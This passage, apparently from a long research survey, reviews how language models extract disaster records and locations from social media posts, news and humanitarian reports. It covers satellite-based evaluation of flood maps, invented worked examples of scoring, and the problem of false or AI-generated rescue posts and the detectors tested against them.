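Event records built from UN documents would most obviously extend EM-DAT, a database that a small team at the University of Louvain in Belgium compiles from sources such as UN agencies, reinsurers and the press. It covers more than 27,000 disasters since 1900, according to IRDR's *Preserving the World’s Collective Disaster Memory*, an appeal for support for the database. Carbon Brief's *EM-DAT* reports that the US aid agency USAID provided 90% of the funding. EM-DAT announced in January 2026 that this grant had ended. Its loss makes methods that need fewer people more attractive.

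EM-DAT records locations as free text, with no fixed order, separator or level of detail. Its staff had geocoded by hand only about 54% of the disasters from 2000 to 2023. Ronco and colleagues automated the work and geocoded 14,215 disasters from 2000 to 2024, or 92% of those with a location in the database. Their task is easier than extraction from reports because EM-DAT's staff have already decided which places belong to which disaster.

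GPT-4o first sorts the place names in each entry into provinces, counties and towns. A program then looks up every name in GADM (a database of administrative boundaries), OpenStreetMap and Wikidata. Each place gets a reliability score from 0 to 4, based on how many of the three sources contain it, how much its GADM and OpenStreetMap outlines overlap, and whether its Wikidata point falls inside them.

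Agreement between the sources is good evidence that they refer to the same place, but it cannot reveal an earlier mistake by GPT-4o, because all three searches start from its version of the name. In the prompt's example, the original entry lists both the Brazilian municipality of Nova Iguaçu and "Northern Nova Iguaçu", and the sample answer keeps only "Nova Iguaçu". This is harmless because the entry includes the whole municipality anyway. But if an entry named only the north and GPT-4o shortened it in the same way, all three sources could agree on the whole municipality, and the wrong area could get a high score.

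Comparing the results with the staff's own geocoding gives a more independent check. Of the GADM outlines, 2.1% fell completely outside the area the staff marked for the disaster, compared with 5.6% in GDIS, an earlier dataset that relied on people for about half of its locations. But GDIS matched the total area of each disaster better. Its median Jaccard index, here calculated from areas instead of words, was 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the GADM outlines. Some of the differences come from changed boundaries or the staff's mistakes. Ronco and colleagues could locate 55% of the records no more precisely than a province or state, so many small floods still cover a large area on the map.

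### A citation for every field

*Verifiable Disaster Storylines and Causal Knowledge Graphs* (Decostanzi, Corbane and colleagues, 2026) also starts from EM-DAT, but adds information about each disaster from news articles and aid reports. Each disaster summary has 17 fields, including the disaster's severity, its causes and its effects on children and schools. For each field, a program searches every page of the documents for relevant passages, so it can find a fact in an annex as easily as one in the introduction. Llama 3 70B then writes an answer from those passages, with citations. Unlike the UNDRR system, this method cannot discover disasters that are missing from EM-DAT.

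The team tested it on a cholera outbreak in Haiti, Hurricane Melissa in the Dominican Republic and the fighting in Syria in late 2024. Nine non-experts reviewed 110 of the retrieved passages and judged 86% relevant to the right disaster. The rest could put facts about one disaster into a summary of another, the same kind of error as the swapped floods.

Citations in the summaries were often poor. Only 71.7% were at least partly relevant to the statement they accompanied, and the cited passages at least partly supported 65.4% of the statements. The model was supposed to write "Unknown" when it had no information, but it often attached citations anyway. When the same model explained the links in a diagram of causes and effects, more than 92% of its citations were at least partly relevant. That task was probably easier because the diagram contains only items already in the summary, while a summary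 has to cover all 17 fields even when the sources lack the information.

Seven of nine experts in the field preferred this version to one that Llama wrote in a single step without citations. On average, the nine experts rated this version 3.67 out of 5 and the other 2.78. They could see which version had citations, so the ratings partly reflect a preference for having any sources at all. They rated their trust in the whole system 6.56 out of 10 on average. The lowest score, a 4, came from an expert who had followed citations back to the original documents and found that some of the reported information did not match them.

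## Checking maps against satellite data in Central Europe and California

Most of the tests so far compare a system's output with labels that people gave to the same texts, so they measure how well it interprets text. But a system can extract every place from every post correctly and still produce a map that leaves out a flooded valley where nobody posted. Finding that mistake requires comparing the map with evidence that doesn't come from the posts, such as satellite data.

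In *Towards multimodal geospatial reasoning* (2026), Hanny, Ghosh Dastidar, Wieland and colleagues checked their maps against satellite data for the September 2024 floods in Central Europe and the January 2025 wildfires in Southern California. They used satellite data only for this check. Their system worked from social media posts, news headlines and weather observations, which usually arrive sooner than satellite data.

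### One decision per hexagon

The grid is H3, a free system that covers the globe with hexagons in 16 sizes. For each hexagon, a program retrieves posts, headlines and weather observations that seem relevant and puts them into a structured prompt. A language model then decides whether the disaster has reached that hexagon. It needed only ten items per decision. Hanny and colleagues compared these decisions with the satellite-derived reference for the same hexagons.

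The posts came from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Twitter now restricts researchers' access to its data. The headlines came from GDELT, which Britain's Office for National Statistics describes as a free database of information that software extracts from online news around the world.

*Bluesky as a social media data source for disaster management* covers the same two disasters, using 676,337 posts collected by keyword. Disaster-related posts peaked at 80% of the daily total, presumably of the posts collected. Affected places drew more posts, but there were large differences between urban and rural areas and between countries.

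Hanny and colleagues also tested two older statistical approaches. Hotspot detection looks for places where posts or headlines cluster, and anomaly detection looks for unusual values, such as exceptional weather. The PreventionWeb entry for the study ranks the methods without giving their scores:

| Method | Result against the satellite reference |
|---|---|
| Weather anomalies | Close to random |
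| Bluesky posts, statistical detection | A measurable but limited signal |
| GDELT headlines, statistical detection | Slightly better than Bluesky |
| Language model with several sources | Substantially better than every statistical method, including those that combined sources |

Headlines probably did better than posts because they name the affected place more consistently. Weather data may have done badly because a storm can soak a whole region but flood only the valleys, and dry wind can cover all of Southern California while only a few districts burn. Weather data can still be useful to a model trained on past floods, such as Google's.

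For the statistical methods, nearly all the useful information came from text. Combining posts with headlines gave the most stable results across all methods. The published ranking does not separate the effect of text from that of the weather data, so it is unknown how much the text contributed to the language model's advantage.

The results on prompts should carry over to a new disaster better than those on how to choose the ten items. Changing the wording of the prompt made little difference, and software that rewrites the prompt to improve its score brought only moderate gains. Prompts without worked examples gave the best balance of precision and recall. For choosing the ten items, a "score-based" method worked best for the floods and a "cell-based" one for the fires. A team facing a new disaster would have to pick a method before it had satellite data to test it against, and two events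 are too few to show whether the hazard, the region or the number of posts caused the difference.

As with the tweets about the Greek wildfires, the language model may have learned from news in its training data which towns the disasters hit, an advantage the statistical methods did not have.

### A flood in sixteen squares

An invented example shows how much the score depends on the size of the cells. Each of the sixteen squares below is 5 km wide, and a river floods four of them. People post about the flood from every flooded square except B1, and a language model reads every post correctly.

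The geocoder puts the posts from B2 and D3 in the right squares. It moves the post from a village in C3 into C4, where the centre of the surrounding district lies. It also mistakes a flooded town in another part of the country for a dry town of the same name in A4.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | dry | **missed** | dry | dry |
| **2** | dry | **found** | dry | dry |
| **3** | dry | dry | **missed** | **found** |
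| **4** | **false** | dry | **false** | dry |

The map marks four squares, two of which flooded, and misses two others that flooded. Suppose someone redraws it with four 10 km squares. Each combines four of the small squares and counts as flooded if any part of it flooded.

| Score | 5 km squares | 10 km squares |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, flooded squares | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Recall, flooded squares | 0.50 | 1.00 |
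| Precision, dry squares | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Recall, dry squares | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Recall for flooded squares doubles, although the system has no new information. B1 now shares a square with B2, which hides the lack of posts from B1, and C3 shares one with C4, which hides the geocoding error. The new map marks 300 km² as flooded, but the four small squares that flooded cover 100 km².

Confusing the two towns creates a false flooded square on both the fine and coarse maps. Without this error, precision for flooded squares would be 0.67 on the fine map and 1.00 on the coarse one. The false square covers 25 km² on the fine map and 100 km² on the coarse one, so a crew using the coarse map would have four times as much dry land to search. Unlike a program that only counts posts, a language model given the misplaced post with local weather data and other local reports might reject it.

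Hanny and colleagues also scored the dry squares, which matters because most of a disaster region is usually unaffected. A blank map of the invented region would be right for 12 of its 16 squares, or 75%, without finding any floods.

Each step up in size makes H3 cells about seven times as large, compared with four times in this example. The score also depends on how much of a cell must be under water to count as flooded, so two systems' scores are comparable only if they use the same cells and the same threshold.

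Official data can also put an event in the wrong cell. *MONITRS* (2025) cites the Loyalton Fire of 2020, which crossed the border between California and Nevada. The US emergency agency FEMA records a disaster's position as the centre of the county, which can be far from the fire. Places named in news articles followed the fire more closely.

*LLM agents for georelating* proposes that language models work out which area a description covers and return a set of grid cells instead of a single point. In the invented region, a report of flooding "all along the river above the town" could mark B1 even if nobody there had posted. The method has had only a preliminary evaluation so far.

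### Late images and hidden water

A satellite image shows the ground at the moment the satellite passes, which may be days after the water peaked. Wieland, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Fusion of geospatial information from remote sensing and social media*, combined satellite flood maps with tweets and building locations for five floods. For each flood, they chose the images closest to the date on which emergency mapping began:

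| Flood | Mapping began | Satellite image | Flooded area in image | Relevant tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2017 | 25 August | 30 August | 134 km² | 12,571 |
| Mozambique, 2019 | 15 March | 19 March | 825 km² | 49 |
| Mexico, 2020 | 8 November | 8 November | 214 km² | 2,434 |
| Germany, 2021 | 15 July | 15 July | 35 km² | 548 |
| Pakistan, 2022 | 10 September | 11 September | 20,584 km² | 2,800 |

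A satellite image taken after the water recedes can make a correct map look wrong. If a map based on posts correctly marks 12 cells as flooded, but four of them drain before the satellite passes, the map's measured precision falls to 0.67, and a more accurate system would not score any higher.

Clouds cause a similar problem, so Wieland and colleagues used radar, which passes through them, as well as ordinary satellite cameras. But radar often misses water between buildings. *Portability of semantic and spatial–temporal machine learning methods to analyse social media* reports that tweets about one hurricane revealed flooded areas that satellite-based emergency mapping had not detected. If a test used that mapping as the reference, those areas would count as false alarms.

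Satellite images also take time to order. According to *Enhancing satellite based emergency mapping* (2025), an authorised user has to request emergency mapping manually and must already know where the disaster is. Further delays follow before a satellite receives its instructions. A rough map made from posts could show where to point the satellite, and a coarse cell may be good enough for this.

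Bernd Resch, who worked on the study of five floods, says that combining satellite data with posts can reduce the time needed from several hours to minutes. His university, Austria's IT:U, reports that the approach worked well in a NATO emergency exercise in Bulgaria in September 2025. An exercise can test whether a system runs quickly and suits its users, but it can't measure how many real floods the system would miss.

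### Combining text with aerial photographs

*CrisiSense-RAG* (Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi, 2026) describes a system that accounts for the delay between posts and images. It estimates what percentage of each zip code was under water at the peak of Hurricane Harvey's flooding, and how much damage the storm did to buildings. One part analyses text and another analyses aerial photographs. When the two disagree, the system gives priority to posts written during the storm for the extent of the flood, and uses photographs taken afterwards as evidence of lasting damage. For example, a photograph of a dry street on 31 August does not override a report that the street was under water on 27 August.

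The system draws on 458,453 tweets, which the team filtered from about 24 million, and on 26,107 records from Houston's 311 line for city services. It also uses rain gauges, 3,507 aerial images and FEMA's records of losses in earlier disasters. Each estimate lists the tweets, calls, images and sensors behind it, so a responder can check them.

Xiao and colleagues tested four language models on 110 zip codes. They used grids of flood depth as the reference, which avoids some of the problems of a single late image. The models' average errors in flood extent ranged from 8.9 to 19.6 percentage points. For a zip code that was 30% flooded, an error of 8.9 points would give an estimate of about 21% or 39%. An estimate that close can distinguish a badly flooded zip code from a dry one, but it does not show which streets are under water.

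The full system reduced the error in flood extent by up to 8.6 points compared with using text alone. That was the largest improvement for any model, so the typical one was smaller. The result shows how much other data add to text, so it doesn't settle the question the grid study leaves open, which is how much text adds to other data. It also comes from a single, very well-documented storm.

Xiao and colleagues wanted the models to estimate the average share of building value destroyed, but unless the prompt explicitly defined damage that way, the models rated how severe it sounded. If a flood destroys 5 of a zip code's 100 equally valuable houses and leaves the rest untouched, the correct answer is 5%, but posts about the five houses would describe total destruction.

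### Flooded land and people in need

Wieland and colleagues argue that flood extent alone is inadequate for setting priorities, because responders also need to know where people and buildings are. The flood on the river Ahr killed more than 110 people, although the 35 km² of flooded land in the German study area was less than 0.2% of the area flooded in Pakistan. Satellite images also miss some effects, such as a flooded ground floor under an intact roof.

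They therefore combine the flood map, the tweets and the buildings into one score per H3 cell. Their method, log-linear pooling, multiplies the values after raising each to the power of a weight:

score ∝ F^a × T^b × B^c

Here F, T and B measure flooding, tweets and buildings in the cell, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights a, b and c set how much each counts.

Multiplication can greatly lower the score of a place with few tweets, even if it is flooded. Suppose a flooded valley has values of 0.9 for flooding, 0.01 for tweets and 0.6 for buildings, while a partly flooded town has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights of one third, the valley scores 0.18 and the town 0.53. If tweets get a weight of only 0.05 and the other two share the rest equally, the valley scores higher than the town, at 0.59 against 0.55. In Mozambique, the team had 49 relevant tweets for 825 km² of flooded land, so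 most flooded cells must have had no tweets.

Wieland and colleagues checked their scores against building-by-building damage assessments and found that readily available data can identify the worst-hit areas. Damaged buildings indicate need better than flooded fields do. But the assessments cover only parts of each study area, and emergency mappers usually choose these parts because they expect damage there, so the test could not reveal a badly damaged village that nobody had thought to map.

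Recall can also be measured by counting people instead of cells. In the invented region of sixteen squares, suppose that B2 has 20,000 residents, D3 has 4,000, C3 has 800 and B1 has 200. The fine map found only half of the flooded squares, but those squares hold 24,000 of the 25,000 residents, a recall of 96%. This measure is closer to what a relief agency needs to decide where to send most of its supplies. For a rescue team, it could hide the most serious failure, since the 200 people in B1 may have posted nothing because the flood had cut off their power and phones.

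## Short posts compared with news and long reports

Posts are short, hurried and often misspelt, while an editor has usually gone over a news article or an agency report. One might therefore expect language models to make more mistakes on posts, and at first sight the results of the seven cases agree:

| Case | Text | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting tweets from 19 disasters | Posts | GPT-4o, macro F1 over nine categories | 0.76 |
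| Locations in Harvey tweets | Posts | GPT-4, F1 for the complete wording of a location | 0.70 |
| Damaged places | Posts | Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, F1 for impacted locations | 0.74 |
| Places in humanitarian reports | Reports | GPT-5, F1 for any overlap with the right place name | 0.92 |
| Google's flood archive | News | Gemini, share of records accurate enough to use | 82% |
| Records from UN documents | Reports | GPT-5, F1 for hazards, places and years | 0.86 |
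| Maps checked by satellite | Posts, headlines and weather | Agreement with satellite data | Ranking only |

The three scores for posts are the lowest, but they do not show that posts are harder, because no two rows measure the same thing. The tasks vary from choosing a category for a tweet to finding a damaged town, and the models range from one that runs on a laptop to GPT-5. The 82% for Google's archive is a share of the records it contains, so it excludes floods that the archive missed.

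The scoring rule alone could explain much of the gap. GPT-5's F1 on humanitarian reports drops from 0.92 to 0.78 when the wording must match exactly, as it had to for the Harvey tweets. Accepting answers that overlap by more than 75% would raise GPT-4's F1 on the Harvey tweets from 0.70 to about 0.78, judging by how far the errors fell when the researchers tried this. The rest of the gap could come from the newer model, or from the Harvey labels, which often required a house number, street, town and zip code in a single answer.

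Studies of posts are hard to compare even with each other. Rangaraj and colleagues propose a standard classification of goals and spatial resolutions, which future tests of language models could also use.

### One flood in two texts

An invented flood shows how the two kinds of text cause different mistakes. Suppose that the River Tave overflows in the town of Harnley. At 23:50 on Thursday 12 March 2026, a resident posts:

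> watter at our door nr the old brige, comin up fast. any1 here got sandbags?? #tavefloods

The next day, a newspaper publishes a 400-word article. These passages contain all of its places and dates:

> Friday 13 March 2026. The river burst its banks late last night, flooding about 40 homes around the medieval bridge in Harnley. By dawn the water had reached the primary school in Stenby, three miles downstream. Residents spent the night in a sports hall in Castle Orrin. Upstream at Aldermoor, a barrier finished last year kept the high street dry. It is the worst flooding in Harnley since November 1998, when two people drowned. After the river swept through Marlick in 2014, the council promised sirens along the whole valley. London has yet to release the money.

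A careful person could extract one record from the post:

- Flood; near an old bridge somewhere on the Tave; 23:50 on 12 March 2026; water at the door of a home and rising.

The hazard is clear despite the spelling, and the platform supplies the time, but the location is hard to determine. Only people who know the town can tell which bridge "the old bridge" is, and a gazetteer search could return Old Bridge, a township in New Jersey. "Here" means wherever the writer is. The hashtag gives the river, but the Tave runs through several towns. A cautious system would leave the post off the map, and a less cautious one might put a pin midway along the river.

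The article yields two records of the current flood:

- Flood; Harnley, around the medieval bridge; late on 12 March 2026; about 40 homes flooded.
- Flood; Stenby; by dawn on 13 March 2026; water at the primary school.

Finding the six place names is easy. The difficulty is that only two of them belong on a map of the current flood:

- Castle Orrin took in the people who had left their homes.
- Aldermoor is in the article because it stayed dry.
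- Marlick flooded in 2014.
- London stands for the government.

A program that mapped every name would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.33. The same program would find no names in the post.

The dates cause further errors. The two drownings happened in 1998, but the sentence also mentions Harnley and the current flood, so a model could easily report two deaths from Thursday night. If another site republished the article on Sunday under a new date, "last night" would seem to mean Saturday. Which floods a model should extract also depends on the purpose. An archive such as Google's should include the floods of 1998 and 2014, while a live map should leave them out.

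### What posts leave out

Like the invented post, many real ones don't name a town. Suwaileh, Imran and colleagues (2020) report in *Are We Ready for this Disaster?* that 68% of tweets in a collection about an earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, named no place. Of the 527 place names in their training data from that collection, 262 were "Christchurch", which would not help anyone find a particular building. Misspellings seem to matter much less, since typos had only a weak effect in the HumAID tests.

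Posts also describe places by their relation to something else. Cheng, a Rutgers researcher, says in the university's *Improving geographic location identification* that extraction tools concentrate on names and often miss relations such as "north of" or "between". Ignoring "near" in the post from Harnley would move the map pin only slightly. But if someone wrote "stuck north of the old bridge", a crew that ignored "north of" might arrive on the wrong side of the river.

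Other data can sometimes narrow down a vague description. *Uncertainty-aware Spatiotemporal Inference of Landslide Events by Fusing Multimodal Social Media Information* (Xu and Brenning, 2026) combines posts with geographic features to infer where a landslide happened. For the flood on the Tave, a similar system could use ground elevation to rule out old bridges whose surroundings are well above the water.

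Posts do have the advantage that they usually concern a single place. Cafferata and colleagues write that posts contain few locations, almost all of them related to the location of the disaster. The tweets that Hameed and colleagues labelled contain about 1.8 locations each, compared with a median of 25 in the excerpts of humanitarian reports. But a related place is not always damaged, as with Athens in the tweet about Mati.

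### What longer texts add and mix up

A news article can give enough context to identify a place that a short post would leave ambiguous. *Scalable Toponym Resolution with LLMs* (Hu, Kersten and Klan, 2025) uses the example of a local news story in which deputies and "Hurricane police" find two missing teenagers. There are towns called Hurricane in Utah and West Virginia. The story later mentions Putnam County, which could be in New York, West Virginia or Indiana. Of these candidates, only West Virginia has both. A tweet that mentioned only "Hurricane police" would not identify the state, and a keyword search for storms might collect it by mistake.

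However, long articles can also cover other events. Rittlinger, Mast and colleagues (2026), in *From text to geoinformation*, collected German web articles about the flood of 14 and 15 July 2021. Their collection runs from 12 July 2021 to 31 August 2024, so it includes warnings, rescues, rebuilding and new flood defences. Because one article often covers several topics, the team sorted about 900 keywords into nine classes, such as predictions, damage to infrastructure and reconstruction, and wrote rules to link each keyword to a place. Their system does not use a language model, but a language model processing the same articles would also have to separate these topics and link each event to the right place. Pooled scores do not show how well a model makes those links.

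Models can also mistake institutions for places. In early 2024, the GDELT Project asked GPT-3.5 for the places in an article about the war in Ukraine, and the model listed the European Union and, with a more detailed prompt, NATO. It missed Moscow on the first run and found it on the second. GPT-4 did best on that article but worst of three models on one about India. Two articles are a tiny sample and these models are long out of date, but the test shows that a model's answers can vary even on edited text.

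Some news articles are also written for people who know the area. *Towards efficient and accessible geoparsing of UK local media* introduces a hand-labelled set of local news stories, because British local newspapers mention small areas and colloquial names that existing tests don't cover. A Harnley newspaper might also write "the old bridge". How well a writer expects readers to know the area may therefore matter as much as the length of the text.

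*Geo-Semantic-Parsing* (2025) describes a tool that finds place names and links them to a knowledge base. The paper tests the tool only on tweets, which it considers a demanding test because of their slang and brevity, and concludes that the results "guarantee" good performance on other texts. This may be true of finding names, but it does not follow for identifying the flooded towns in an article, because most tweets barely test whether a system can exclude places that are mentioned but were not flooded.

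### Training on news, testing on tweets

Suwaileh's team fine-tuned BERT on different training sets, including one of Reuters news stories and one of general tweets. They then measured how well each version found place names in tweets from five disasters: floods in Chennai, Houston and Louisiana, Hurricane Sandy, and the Christchurch earthquake. The scores below are averages across the five disasters.

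With labels for people and organisations as well as places, training on news gave an F1 of 0.54 and training on general tweets gave 0.58. With labels for places only, the scores rose to 0.66 for news and 0.70 for general tweets. Training on tweets from the same disaster gave 0.84. Switching from news to general tweets therefore improved the score less than dropping the labels for people and organisations or using tweets from the same disaster.

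When place was the only label, the model missed more places after training on news stories than after training on general tweets (recall of 0.62 against 0.70), but the names it marked as places were correct about as often (precision of 0.74 against 0.73). The amount of training data does not explain the lower recall, because the news set contained more than twice as many place names.

The country mattered more than the kind of text in at least one case. When Suwaileh and colleagues trained BERT on tweets from four disasters in the United States and New Zealand, it scored only 0.51 on tweets from a fifth, in Chennai, compared with 0.62 after training on news and 0.71 after training on general tweets. They recommend training on disaster tweets over general ones, but in the other four tests disaster tweets improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.04.

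Repeated place names explain the result for the same disaster. For the three floods, the training tweets contained between 85% and 93% of the distinct place names in the test tweets, an advantage the model would not have at the start of a new disaster.

These results are from 2020 and may not hold for prompted language models, whose pre-training probably included plenty of both news and tweets. The finding about Chennai is more likely to still apply, because a model can handle the style of tweets and still lack information about a particular city's streets.

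### Ambiguous names in news articles

Three standard tests use news to measure how well a system chooses between places with the same name. GeoVirus has 229 articles about epidemics, TR-News has 118 documents from 36 sources, and the Local-Global Lexicon (LGL) has 588 articles from 78 newspapers. The place names in LGL are especially ambiguous, and 41% of them refer to small populated places.

Horde-Vo and colleagues used these articles to test text encoders with and without the structure of a gazetteer. Each encoder compares a name and its surrounding words with descriptions of 51,249 places. The free search picks the place with the most similar description. The guided search starts with large regions, keeps the best matches and then looks only at smaller places inside them.

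Guidance mostly helped the system find the right country. With the BGE encoder and descriptions from Wikipedia, it raised the share of LGL names placed in the right country from 53% to 87%, but the share placed within 161 km of the right location rose only from 39% to 45%. With the Gemma encoder and descriptions built from the gazetteer, guidance lowered the share within 161 km from 47% to 36% and raised the average error from about 1,800 to 3,800 km. Horde-Vo and colleagues suggest that encoders represent provinces and similar areas poorly, so a search that has to pass through them can go wrong.

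This is weaker evidence about long texts than it appears. The test used news articles, but the encoders received only 50 words around each name, about as many as in a long tweet, so they lacked most of the context that distinguishes an article from a post. In the story about the missing teenagers, such an excerpt could easily leave out Putnam County.

Hu, Kersten and Klan let the model use more of the text. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on LGL to identify all the place names in a text at once, with up to 17 candidates from GeoNames for each. It placed 93% of names within 161 km of the right location, compared with 90% for an earlier version that handled names one at a time without candidates. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much the wider context contributed. The result also cannot be compared with the encoders' scores on LGL, because Mistral was trained on that dataset.

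The seven test sets included tweets, news, Wikipedia articles and historical texts, and the 93% covers all of them together. The tweets account for only about 3,100 of the 83,365 names. If the 93% is a share of all names, the model could have got half of the names in tweets wrong and lost less than 2 percentage points.

It is also not a clean test of moving from news to posts. In *Toponym resolution leveraging lightweight and open-source large language models and geo-knowledge*, which describes the earlier version, Hu, Kersten and colleagues (2024) added 145 short texts written by ChatGPT to the training data because LGL's articles were mostly long and about the United States.

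### The missing direct comparison

A fair test would give one current model both posts and full articles about the same disaster, ask for the same information and score the answers by the same rules. No published study appears to have done this.

The satellite check by Hanny and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. Headlines are as short as posts, so length cannot explain their slight advantage in this check. A more likely reason is that headlines name places consistently, which an editor can ensure. But the study compared the two sources by whether they revealed a disaster in each hexagon on the map, and did not test whether a model could extract the right places from each text.

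CrisisFACTS, a shared research task, supplies tweets, Reddit and Facebook messages, and online news about the same disasters, which could be used to compare short posts with news directly. According to *DQNC2S* (2024), its 2022 edition covers eight disasters, including Hurricane Florence, with 180,286 texts from 15 days, and a flood in Maryland, with 37,598 from four days. Most teams leave out Facebook because of restrictions on its data. In *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting*, Seeberger and Riedhammer (2024) used the language model LLaMA-13b to extract facts from these sources.

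The task combines all the sources into daily summaries, so a good summary doesn't show which kind of text the model handled better. To find out, someone would have to label the flooded places and dates in a few hundred tweets and articles about the Maryland flood, then run the same prompt on both. The labels should also record how precise each place is. Otherwise a model that finds "Maryland" in an article would get the same credit as one that finds a street in a tweet.

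### Speed, detail and editing

The text that is easiest to extract from may not be the most useful to a responder. A resident can post while the water is rising, but a reporter must first learn about the flood and write the story. Few studies have measured how far news lags behind posts in the same disaster. The available figures, such as the ten minutes the volunteers took per message in Haiti, measure how quickly people or systems processed the reports. *Portability of semantic and spatial–temporal machine learning methods to analyse social media* describes tweet maps that showed the areas hit by Hurricane Florence at six-hour intervals.

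Satellite maps are often slower, but not always. In 2017, *E2mC* reported that users of the European Union's emergency mapping service often waited as long as 48 to 72 hours after a disaster for its maps. Rittlinger and colleagues note that for the German flood of July 2021, the same service had maps dated 15 July, the second day of the flood, and updated them several times over the following week. Official studies take far longer. Among the UN documents, the study of New York's infrastructure appeared two years after Hurricane Sandy, too late to help with rescue, though it could still help with planning.

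Posts can also give the most precise locations, down to a house number, but few of the Harvey tweets named even a street. News reports more often name a town or neighbourhood. Humanitarian reports and disaster databases tend to give districts or provinces, which may be enough to decide where to send food but not to find a house.

An editor can correct a news article's spelling, add the name of the town and hold back unconfirmed claims, whereas posts reach the public without this step. But several newspapers may print the same agency story, so five articles may not be five independent checks. Editing also does not prevent later errors, such as a model attributing drownings from 1998 to the current flood.

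Each source can fill some of the other's gaps, which may be why Hanny's team got their most stable results by using posts and headlines together. In the invented flood, the article suggests that "the old bridge" is the medieval one in Harnley, although Stenby might have an old bridge too. The post adds a time and shows that the water had reached a particular home. But the article didn't come out until Friday, and the person who wrote the post had been waiting since the night before.

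## False reports, rare urgent messages and human checking

A system can extract every detail of a post correctly and still produce a false record if the post is false. On 1 January 2024, an earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula in central Japan. That evening, a man in Saitama, near Tokyo, posted about a dozen pleas on X claiming that his family was trapped under a collapsed house. He had copied an address in the city of Wajima from a map on his phone, and later admitted that he wanted a lot of responses, The Japan Times (2024) reported. A system working correctly would have classified these posts as rescue requests, extracted the complete address and marked the house on a map.

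### False, old and invented posts

Some of the best figures on false rescue requests come from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*. The research institute NICT produced them with D-SUMM, a system it built to extract disaster reports from a 10% sample of Japanese posts on X. NICT found 1,091 rescue requests in the first 24 hours after the Noto earthquake and estimated that 104 (10%) were false. After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, it judged only one of 573 to be false.

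The Noto estimate is rough. NICT looked for addresses that don't exist and for content that matched reported hoaxes, so it could have missed a false plea with a real address. X counted about 21,000 posts connected with false rescue requests, while scaling up NICT's sample gives about 1,000. X may have counted over a longer period or included posts by people who passed the pleas on.

False pleas for help sent rescuers to the wrong places. Ishikawa's police dispatched a crew after one post about a family under a collapsed building, according to the nippon.com article *Disaster and Disinformation*. For its *Survey Results on Digital Utilization Trends in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (2025), the ministry interviewed 57 organisations and learned of rescue teams that had gone out because of false posts and found nobody in need. In its questionnaires to individuals, about 5% of residents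 reported actual damage or inconvenience from uncertain information, compared with 32.6% of people who had been staying in the area temporarily. The published summary does not give the number of wasted trips or show whether anyone waited longer for help because of them.

Many other false posts reuse real material from earlier disasters. After an earthquake off Aomori, in northern Japan, TikTok users passed off videos of past tsunamis as new (Adnkronos, *Aomori Quake Disinformation Spreads on Social Media*, 2025). Floods and mudslides killed at least 616 people in Nepal on 26 August 2026. The debris reached the valley floor at about 8:30 a.m., and the first misattributed video was online by lunchtime, according to Borkotoky's *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (2026). A week later, Atkinson's *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* reported that other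 clips of the flood were AI-generated or came from different countries. A system that matches photographs to places, like the one tested on Harvey images, could locate an old picture correctly and still give the flood the wrong date.

Some false posts don't rely on pictures. 央广网's *AI合成、旧视频拼接！这些灾害新闻全是假的* (2026), a list of debunked rumours from China National Radio's website, reports that in July 2026 Chinese police penalised someone who had made a baseless claim that a tornado in the city of Ezhou had killed eight people. The post included a hazard, a place and a death toll, which make up most of an event record.

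False posts can reach very large audiences. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, found 33 X posts about Hurricane Helene that made claims FEMA later debunked and together drew more than 160 million views. PBS (2025) reported that AI-made videos of Hurricane Melissa in 2025, including one of sharks in a Jamaican hotel pool, had millions of views. In *MASH* (2025), a dataset of posts about the 2024 hurricanes, about 18% of the TikTok and YouTube posts are labeled false. View counts don't measure harm, though, and few people who watched the shark video were in a position to send rescuers.

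After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in December 2025, a picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, in north-west England, spread online. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while it inspected the bridge, and 32 trains ran late, according to 1News (2025). The bridge was undamaged and the picture was probably AI-generated. In Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), a government minister defends the decision on the grounds that Network Rail treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report. If the damage had been real, the delay would have been minor compared with the danger of running trains over the bridge.

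### Asking a model whether a post is true

One possible defence is to filter out AI-written posts. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested whether detectors can recognise them. The study took 3,000 real posts from nine disasters and made three more versions of each: a copy proofread by a language model, a new post that the model wrote from the same facts, and an emotional version of that new post. A good detector should flag both versions of the new post, but not the original or the proofread copy.

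The table shows some of the results. For the strict setting, Zhou and Zhan used posts from other disasters to set each detector's threshold so that it would flag at most 5% of human posts. OSM-Det is a detector built for social media. Qwen and Llama are general language models, and the researchers asked them directly who had written each post.

| Detector | Setting | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged |
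|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Strict | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| OSM-Det | Strict | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| OSM-Det | Default | 39.0% | 37.8% |
| Llama | Balanced | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| OSM-Det, retrained on disaster posts | Strict | 28.1% | 1.7% |

The results in the first four rows are close to chance. Qwen's 3.6% was the best strict result among the 14 combinations of general models and methods, but Qwen flagged human posts more often than AI posts.

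Retraining seems to help, but part of the gain came from unintended clues in the data Zhou and Zhan had prepared. Their clean-up had left a stray retweet marker in 10.8% of the AI posts and in none of the human ones. A simple classifier that used only seven surface features, such as this marker and post length, did better than the retrained detector at separating original posts from the factual AI versions. When Zhou and Zhan removed such clues and retrained the detector, it lost about 60% of its advantage over chance on that comparison.

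The language models in these tests have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a leading model from 2026 might do better. But in 7% of the sets, the factual AI post was identical to the proofread human one, so no detector could tell them apart by their text. Even a perfect detector would not solve the problem, because the AI posts in this test repeat facts from real posts, and removing them would mostly remove accurate reports. A flood victim may use a language model to translate a plea for help, and the man in Saitama could write his without one.

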